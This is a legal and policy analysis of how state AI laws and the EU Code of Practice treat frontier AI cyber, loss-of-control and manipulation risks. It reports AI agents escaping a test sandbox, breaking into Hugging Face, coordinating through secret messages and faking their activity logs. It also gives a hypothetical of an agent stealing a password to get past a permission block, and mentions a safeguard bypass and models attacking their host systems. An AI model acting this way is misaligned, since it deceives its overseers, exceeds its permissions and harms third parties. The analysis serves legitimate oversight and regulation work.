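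The problem is smaller when a developer assesses a model in advance, because catastrophic risk covers what could happen. A model that needs five human decisions per intrusion could soon need none, and some attackers will leave it running as soon as it works well enough. Anthropic's report is therefore good evidence of a risk that a developer has to assess, even though the campaign doesn't fit the clause. The clause's condition on human involvement matters most for a model that makes skilled hackers much more effective but can't complete an attack alone. Such a model could help a gang do $3 billion of damage, yet its developer might still have no catastrophic cyber risk to assess.

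### OpenAI's High and Critical models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The model passed 80% of the company's simulated network operations, compared with 53% for its predecessor. A model passed a simulation if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios.

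OpenAI considered misuse by people the most immediate and important cyber risk at this level, but the state cyber clause leaves out most of that risk. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop a general method of getting past the company's safeguards against such misuse.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated as Critical on 1 September, is closer to the statutory wording. OpenAI says that at this level it has to guard against both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorized actions by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into harmful cyber assistance, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding systems when they faced very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

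A model can reach the Critical threshold by planning and executing a new kind of attack when given only a general goal, which is what the criminal on holiday needs. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra was mostly about finding flaws and building working exploits, which is preparation for an attack rather than the attack itself. OpenAI says Astra can do this "without a person guiding each step", but that doesn't mean nobody supervises it. GTG-1002 had human operators, and they didn't guide each step either. But SB 53 requires thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and it would be very hard to argue that Astra's capabilities couldn't.

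*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and by tightening security requirements. The proposal would extend the law's coverage of models that act without permission, but would not add coverage of human attackers who use a released model.

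### Whether a company's wider category becomes binding

SB 53 could still reach human-directed attacks indirectly because, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, a large frontier developer can face penalties for failing to comply with its own framework. For example, a developer might be penalized if it promised in its framework to block users who seek help with cyberattacks, then switched off the filter that blocked them.

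The attorney general could point out that the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework. The company could reply that the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise about other risks has no legal force even if it appears in the same document. The attorney general has the better argument where one safeguard covers both kinds of risk. The filter that stops a hacker who supervises his agent also stops one who would leave it running unsupervised, so it is part of how the company manages catastrophic risk.

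A company can avoid most of this dispute by choosing which document to put its promises in. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses for SB 53, addresses catastrophic risks as the act defines them. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The wider cyber category in the Preparedness Framework therefore probably has no direct legal force in California. The separation isn't perfect, because the governance framework also serves the EU Code, which covers help to human attackers. If OpenAI broke a promise in the governance framework that it had made mainly for the EU Code, it would have to explain why the promise wasn't part of its Californian framework.

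Anthropic's documents differ in the other direction. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a separate threshold for cyberattack, but its compliance framework for SB 53 covers "cyber offense", and its summary of that framework does not limit the category to unsupervised attacks. A broad category is more likely to be binding in a legal document than in a voluntary one.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early public dispute over the duty to comply. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The safeguards concerned misalignment, such as a model deceiving the company or sabotaging its research. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model with High cyber capability could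 also operate independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

Both readings have some support in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. Its list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the neighboring description of the risk, which says a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a company checking its obligations would consult the list of safeguards. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

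OpenAI's factual defense was also weaker than its reply suggested. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also acknowledged that its internal monitoring, which reviewed activity after the fact, would not have been adequate for a formal report on these safeguards. If the requirement applied, OpenAI appears not to have met it. An honest misreading may not be a complete defense, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not failures to follow a framework, though severity does affect the size of the penalty. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

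The accusation came from outsiders comparing published documents, which is roughly how ARI had expected enforcement to begin. It doesn't settle the question about human attackers, because the disputed safeguards were for a model acting on its own. It also predates the governance framework. Anyone making the same complaint about a later model would first have to show that the framework contains the promise, or that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading.

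Even when the wording is clear, much depends on the company's own judgment, as the case of Astra shows. The 2025 Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026 the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, resumed smaller work under stricter controls, and held back its largest run until 28 August while it set higher security standards. Four days later, when it considered the safeguards sufficient, it announced that Astra was Critical. Because OpenAI decided when the model had crossed the threshold, it also decided when its commitment to halt began to apply.

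## Autonomy: unsupervised crime and loss of control

One item in SB 53 covers murder, assault, extortion, theft and cyberattacks committed by a model without meaningful human supervision. A separate item covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, whether or not it breaks any law. Together, the two items cover much of what AI companies called autonomy in 2023.

### One category becomes two

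The companies used "autonomy" for abilities that tend to develop together. A model that can work for days without help could rent a server, copy itself there and earn the money to pay for it. It could also do much of an AI researcher's job. Grouping these abilities makes sense for a company because long, unassisted tasks can test for all of them.

The state laws cover two kinds of conduct by a model, committing crimes against other people and evading the control of the people in charge of it. They leave out long independent work because it harms nobody by itself, and they count self-replication only as a way of evading control. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and runs a profitable translation business there for six months. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have called for stronger safeguards on a model able to do this. Under SB 53, the situation is a catastrophic risk only if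 the copy could foreseeably cause harm on the statutory scale.

The control item refers to users as well as developers. If an agent that manages a chemical plant ignores the operator's order to stop, it has evaded its user's control, even if the developer could still cut off the agent's access to the model.

The EU Code puts most of this in one entry, loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The entry names ways this could happen, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Signatories must assess the risk without first asking whether a single incident could exceed a fixed number of deaths or dollars. Unlike the state list, the entry has no item for unsupervised crime. A model that defrauds pensioners on its user's instructions while he is away is still doing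 what he asked, so it would not count as a loss of control.

| Danger | Developers' policies | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | In the autonomy category in 2023 and 2024; less prominent since | Only as a way of evading control | Named under loss of control |
| Long independent work | Tested as a sign of autonomy | No | Not by itself |
| Serious crime that nobody supervises | No separate category | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | No separate entry |
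| Deceiving the developer | No separate category in 2023; now mostly under misalignment | Reportable on certain conditions | Named under loss of control |
| Automated AI research | A threshold at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | No | Only as a route to loss of control |

### AI research done by AI

No state law treats the automation of AI research as a danger in itself. Suppose a company's models take over its research and in three months produce a successor that its staff would have needed two years to build. The staff approve every step, and nobody gets hurt. The company has to assess the successor for risks such as weapons help and cyberattacks, but it has much less time to do so before the next model arrives. That shortage of time is a large part of why companies set thresholds for automated research, but no provision in the state laws depends on it.

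One clause of SB 53 comes close to addressing AI models that do AI research. It requires a company's frontier AI framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company may therefore have to assess whether a model that writes training code could plant a hidden flaw in its successor. The clause covers sabotage by a model doing AI research, but not the speed at which the model does legitimate research.

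According to Random Lengths News, the panel of experts that advised Governor Newsom in autumn 2026 wants to fill the gap by letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. *Trust but Verify* likewise concludes that California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, but defines it as the full automation of AI research.

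A company could easily avoid a cap that applied only when there was no human input by keeping one researcher to approve each new design. Disclosure of computing would also reveal partial automation, so it looks like the more useful of the two proposals. It would need a careful definition of automation, though, since a coding assistant that writes half of an engineer's program already automates some AI development.

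### Crimes without a criminal mind

Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. In California, murder requires malice, which can mean an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property. Assault requires only that the person act deliberately and know the facts that make the act likely to injure someone. Nobody knows how to establish whether a language model has intentions in this sense.

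SB 53 avoids part of the problem by asking whether the conduct would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". It could mean any of three things:

- A court could ignore the state of mind and look only at the outward act. Then any fatal accident might count as murder, although a human who caused the same accident would not be a murderer.
- A court could require proof that the model itself had the intent. The item would then cover almost nothing.
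- A court could infer purpose from behavior, as juries do with people. It would ask what a person who did the same things, with the same information, must have intended.

The last reading fits the statutory words best. Suppose a model running a town's water treatment unsupervised overnight adds too much chlorine and 60 people die. If a faulty sensor misled it, the same act by a person would be an accident, so the item wouldn't apply. If its written reasoning shows that it worked out the dose would kill people and went ahead to meet a cost target, the same act by a person would be murder, so the item would apply. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not match what actually produced the model's behavior.

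In a third, harder version, the model ignores three alarms but never infers that anyone might die. A person who did that might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which is not one of the four crimes. SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act would probably have covered this case because both included crimes of gross negligence. The list of four crimes therefore excludes many of the disasters that a careless but harmless-seeming model is most likely to cause.

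A developer assessing a model before anything goes wrong can use simulations to test whether the model could plausibly do such things, without settling what it intends. Intent matters much more after an incident, when the developer must decide whether it has something to report.

### Evasion, malfunction and bad instructions

SB 53 defines neither "evading" nor "control". In ordinary use, to evade something is to get around it, so the clearest cases involve a limit that someone set and that the model got past. Consider an agent that wipes a hospital's live database:

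1. The administrator told it to delete a folder of old test files but typed the name of the wrong folder. The agent followed a bad instruction.
2. The administrator named the right folder, and the agent confused it with another. That is a malfunction.
3. The system refused the agent permission to delete anything, so the agent found a colleague's password and used it. That is evasion, even if the agent was only trying to finish the job.

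Real cases mix these. An administrator might tell an agent to finish the cleanup "whatever it takes", and the agent might then use the password to get past a limit. The user arguably told it to, but the instruction was vague, and a sensible employee would not have read it as permission to steal a password. Evasion therefore seems the better description, though a developer could reasonably argue otherwise.

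People can also lose control of a robot without it evading them, for example when a network failure stops a shutdown command from reaching it. The definition of catastrophic risk uses "evading the control", but the reporting rules use "loss of control", so the developer probably has to report the incident if the robot breaks a warehouse worker's wrist.

The control item is better read as requiring the model itself to evade its developer's control, so a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's rules, would not count. A hacker who jailbreaks a model has evaded the developer's control, and one could argue that the model has too. But if jailbreaks counted, the item would cover most attacks that a human directs with a misused model. That would largely restore the coverage of assisted cyberattacks that the legislature removed in September 2025.

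### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the break-in. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well agents find and exploit software flaws, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and used two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processor. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, and the agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. Its investigators believe that the agents were looking for benchmark solutions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

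In August, OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. METR, the testing group, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also said the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The investigation covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

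| Part of the definition | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: unsupervised cyberattack | Probably |
| Catastrophic risk: evading the developer's control | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | The breach came nowhere near; a repeat might |
| Incident: access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Incident: harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized | Almost certainly not |
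| Incident: loss of control, with death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Incident: deceiving the developer | Arguable |

The conduct tests are the easier part of the definition to apply. Escaping the sandbox meant getting past a limit that OpenAI had set, even though the agents' task was to exploit software and they were arguably following instructions. Whether the cyberattack item applies depends on how closely the agents were supervised. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports an allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape after assuring the public that its testing had constant oversight. If the oversight was in fact constant, the attack might not count as unsupervised. The control item would still apply, since a model can evade people who are watching it.

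The breach was too small to be a catastrophe, but a risk can be catastrophic before it causes any harm. OpenAI had to consider whether hundreds of agents with these abilities could do more than $1 billion of damage on another occasion. They plausibly could if their targets were less isolated and their goal more destructive. So SB 53 probably required OpenAI to assess and manage the kind of risk that the breach revealed, even if it did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

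### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The fourth part of the incident definition requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Faking activity logs is a strong example if OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents. Secret messages are weaker evidence because an agent can use an unapproved channel without misleading anyone about what it is doing.

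Deception also has to occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is narrower than the one Mission Local describes, which covers incidents during any evaluation and would exclude the whole episode. The actual exception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, and OpenAI did not design it to see whether they would falsify records.

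The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the most doubtful. OpenAI could argue that five datasets are far from a catastrophe and that it had deliberately reduced the model's safeguards for the test. But the breach showed that its agents could escape, coordinate in large numbers and hide some of what they did, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is the risk the company perceived before July, the condition looks satisfied. On balance, there is a decent case that OpenAI should have reported the breach, though a court could easily disagree.

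### What California officials said

California's Office of Emergency Services took the opposite view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to require companies to report every security breach.

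Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, and METR's evidence about the logs also came out in late August. Snow's conclusion was sound for the parts of the definition that require death or injury, but he may not have known the facts that matter most to the deception clause. The spokesperson's later statement doesn't address that clause.

There is no public record of any developer filing a critical safety incident report in California over the Hugging Face breach or the other agent incidents of 2026. Developers may still have filed them, since the reports are exempt from public records requests and the office's first anonymized, combined summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

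Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered three outside organizations, and Meta disclosed unauthorized access by its agents. Reuters tied OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local concluded that SB 53 covered none of these incidents either. That is probably right because no deaths or injuries were reported, though an incident would still be covered if a model had deceived its developer in a way that met the fourth part.

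A much smaller event can be reportable. If an escaped agent disrupts an ambulance dispatch system for ten minutes and one patient dies as a result, the developer has 15 days to report it. If the same agent copies the medical records of three million people, the developer may not have to report it under SB 53, although privacy laws may require a report. Injury is a poor sign of how serious an escape is, because an agent operating inside other people's computers can be alarming long before anyone gets hurt.

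The injury condition may have been a late addition. A California State Senate press release on an earlier draft of SB 53 gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident and didn't mention injury. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later listed changes that answered opponents' concerns, including one that limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the press release's description, the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable.

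Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It might have, because the bill would have required developers to report a model that did something no user had asked for, even without deception or injury. But the event also had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale as under the deception clause.

The New York and Illinois laws would not cover much more from January 2027. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four-part definition, and so does Illinois's SB 315, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Their deadlines are better, though. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that hasn't decided whether an event qualifies could say the period hasn't begun. In New York and Illinois,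 the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

### The lawsuit and the proposed changes

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach and other incidents, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta could have considered SB 53's ban on misleading statements, given the alleged assurance about oversight. He would have had to show that the assurance concerned catastrophic risk and was not both reasonable and made in good faith.

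According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld the full set of incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it will keep working with Bonta's office.

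Johnson also quotes the complaint's description of the breach as "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so that description would also help a claim under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations differently, and the injunction Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money.

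One incident in the complaint shows how loosely people use "loss of control". On 20 September an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The agent evaded a control, and OpenAI at least failed to use the control it had. But the company could apparently have shut the agent down at any time, so this may not be loss of control in the EU Code's sense.

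The amendment that OpenAI requested in August would cover some of these cases. It concerns conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to the request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face breach fits that description even though it involved no death or billion-dollar loss. The September escape probably doesn't, unless the agent broke through the chatbot's security. An attack confined to OpenAI's own systems doesn't fit either, although the complaint alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access there.

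Newsom's panel recommended wider incident reporting, a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, and a requirement that developers show they can shut down their models in an emergency. The legislators who wrote the three state laws had asked for faster action in September. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

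## The EU's systemic risk list and its manipulation category

The three state laws have closed lists, so developers have no duty under them to assess other harms. The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, a recital (an explanatory passage in the preamble) gives examples, and the Code of Practice turns both into instructions for the companies that sign it. Signatories must always assess four risks, including the manipulation of large numbers of people, which is missing from all three state laws.

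### The definition in the AI Act

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act, which has three conditions:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. The risk has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
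3. The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use those products.

This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. A company therefore couldn't ignore the risk of many small nerve agent attacks by arguing that each would kill too few people. The Act also doesn't limit systemic risk to listed kinds of conduct, so a model that made the same mistake in thousands of products could in principle pose one.

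The first condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a model marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and 400 employers use hiring software built on it. The harm to fundamental rights is serious and spreads along the value chain, but a much weaker model could have the same bias. The Act doesn't settle whether "specific" means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm, in which case this isn't a systemic risk. If the harm only has to arise from what advanced models can do, it might be one, because employers are more likely to hand hiring decisions to a model that seems good at them.

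Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and economic security. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) notes that the examples are not exhaustive. The recital also lists dangers that international efforts have already identified, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models, as well as harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a risk listed in recital 110 still has to meet the definition of systemic risk.

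### Two tracks

Independent experts wrote the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published. It has two tracks for deciding which risks a signatory must deal with. Appendix 1.4 names the four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A signatory must treat all four as systemic risks for every model the chapter covers.

For all other risks, the company follows a process:

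1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It starts from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition.
2. It analyses each risk's nature and sources. The three conditions of Article 3(65) are essential. Other features count in favor, for example that the harm would be fast, irreversible or likely to set off further harm.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

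Appendix 1.1 lists examples that signatories must draw on in the first step. The examples include major accidents, public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and illegal or hateful content.

Suppose a company sees signs that some people who talk to its chatbot for hours a day are becoming isolated and delusional. Public mental health is among the examples, so the company has to consider this risk. The impact could be significant, because millions of people use the model and other companies build companion apps on it. It is less clear that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. People became attached to very simple chatbots decades ago, but a model that remembers months of conversation and argues well can probably feed a delusion in ways that a simple one can't.

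If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and hold back the model unless it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has no further duty under this process until new information changes its decision.

The two tracks also differ in how a company decides what risk is acceptable. For a specified risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For a risk that it has identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. That flexibility is sensible because the danger in the chatbot example may depend less on the model's capabilities than on how often it goes along with a user's delusion. A limit on that rate in tests would be a better criterion than a capability tier.

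A weakness of the open track is that the company judges its own product and has a commercial reason to keep the list short. But it must record its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The Act itself also requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can disagree with a company that left a risk out.

Incident reporting doesn't depend on either track. Signatories must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. These incidents include serious harm to a person's mental health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One user's psychotic episode could therefore require a report in the EU, but almost certainly not in California.

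### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Code went through three drafts before the final version. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first to 14 November 2024. Law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, lists six systemic risks in that draft, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research.

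| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, winter 2024–25 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Inside loss of oversight | Inside loss of control | Inside loss of control |
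| Manipulation | Listed | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Mandatory, if illegal | Optional | Open track |
| Public mental health, concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Open track |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already narrowed the discrimination category to illegal discrimination that resulted from a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. Its two examples were the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people and the transfer of a model's bias to many products built on it.

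The drafters also published the considerations behind their choice of risks, which included whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess each risk and whether earlier work had shown that at least parts of it could be assessed. Discrimination was on the resulting list, so the drafters apparently thought at the time that developers could test for it.

In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", along with privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The drafters said they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They described some of the removed risks as serious, but thought that the AI Act's rules on AI systems and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

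Civil society groups had been unhappy even when discrimination was on the list. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2024) complained in its comments on the first draft that the list favored theoretical safety risks over documented harms to rights. After the third draft, CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. CAIDP, a policy group that had taken part in the drafting, also protested that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights. The AI company Hugging Face had objected to the choice of risks since the first draft and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns.

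In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants said that if assessing these risks were optional, outside evaluators would examine only the ones the company had chosen, and the company could refuse to tell the businesses building on its model about any others.

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act raised the objection with the most legal weight. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, they wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between Parliament, member states and the Commission that produced the Act. They warned of the consequences if the companies behind the most powerful models adopted more extreme political positions, facilitated election manipulation or contributed to discrimination. The election example was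 weaker than the discrimination one, because assessing harmful manipulation was still mandatory.

The drafters' point about other laws is only partly convincing. Discrimination law can make an employer liable for using a biased hiring system, and the AI Act has its own duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software. But these rules mostly apply to the companies that build or use a particular system. If 300 hiring products depend on one model, 300 companies have to find the same bias separately, and none of them may be able to retrain the model, while its developer could correct the bias once for all of them.

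Other laws also deal with manipulation. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, and the third draft cited the Commission's guidelines on that ban when it defined harmful manipulation. If overlap with other laws were enough to make a risk optional, manipulation should have been optional too.

A stronger argument is that discrimination isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an article by critics of the draft, understood this to be the drafters' main reason. Bias is common in weak models, and more capable models aren't necessarily more biased. The critics can reply that recital 110 names discrimination as an example of systemic risk, which would be odd if discrimination could never qualify. The most natural way to reconcile these points is to say that discrimination sometimes qualifies,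 depending on the model and how widely people use it. That favors the open track over a permanent place on either list.

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, gave the critics part of what they wanted. In the third draft, the drafters had described the additional risks as ones that companies "may choose to assess". Under the final text, a signatory must consider risks to public health, fundamental rights and the other protected interests, and draw on the examples in doing so. The examples now include public mental health and concentration of power, but discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

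### Who signed, and what they did with the open track

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025, since updated) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by early September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

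Many of the signatories don't make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to raise it or add thresholds based on capability.

The Code's list is mandatory only for signatories. Meta, which did not sign, must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act, but it can argue for its own list. The AI Office acknowledged this problem in a note to the second draft, saying that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider and that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines, but the four specified risks remained in the Code.

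Two signatories' published frameworks show little sign that the companies have used the open track to identify risks beyond the Code's four specified ones. The categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework match those four, and Google's 2026 Frontier Safety Framework covers much the same areas. Going by these categories, neither company has identified discrimination, public mental health or concentration of power as a systemic risk of its models.

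The companies still consider these harms. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. This also shows that developers can measure at least part of the risk to mental health. But running a test voluntarily is different from having a duty to withhold a model until the risk is acceptable.

Signatories send the AI Office their full frameworks and a report on each model, but they publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. This makes it hard for anyone but the regulator to tell whether a company analyzed a risk carefully and rejected it or barely considered it.

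The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it can now demand documents and evaluate models itself. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep the Code applied consistently. On 9 September, the Commission's page on the Code described the taskforce but no investigation or penalty. A dispute over a risk that a company had left out would be a useful early case, because the Commission would have to explain how it interprets "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

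Staff may be a bigger constraint than legal powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and pay technical staff much higher salaries. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier developments. Checking 15 companies' reasoning about risks they decided not to assess would take a lot of skilled work, and the AI Office could easily put it off while it also has to deal with AI agents breaking into companies.

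### What counts as harmful manipulation

Manipulation was on the EU list in all four versions, but its definition changed each time. The first draft's examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge, according to *EU's draft AI code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The second draft focused on large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. The third covered distorting people's behavior so that they made decisions they would not otherwise have made, causing significant harm on a large scale. It named large-scale fraud but did not mention elections.

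The final Code covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Because beliefs count as well as behavior, a campaign that convinced millions of people of a falsehood could qualify even if none of them acted on it. The final text also again includes harm to democratic processes.

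The clearest case of manipulation would be a foreign intelligence agency using a model to run 50,000 fake online personas that befriend voters over several weeks and then persuade them that their polling stations have closed. The personas would deceive voters and adapt to each one. Targeting a few high-stakes decision-makers can also count, for example if a model posed as an old colleague and talked three members of a central bank's board into a disastrous decision.

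Ordinary campaigning is harder to classify. A party might use a model to write letters to two million voters, each with accurate arguments chosen for the recipient's interests. This is personalised targeting of a large population, but it's hard to see what it distorts. The Code defines deception but not distortion, so a company would have to decide for itself where persuasion becomes distortion. A reasonable test is whether the technique would still work if people knew about it, which is probably true of the letters but not of the fake friends.

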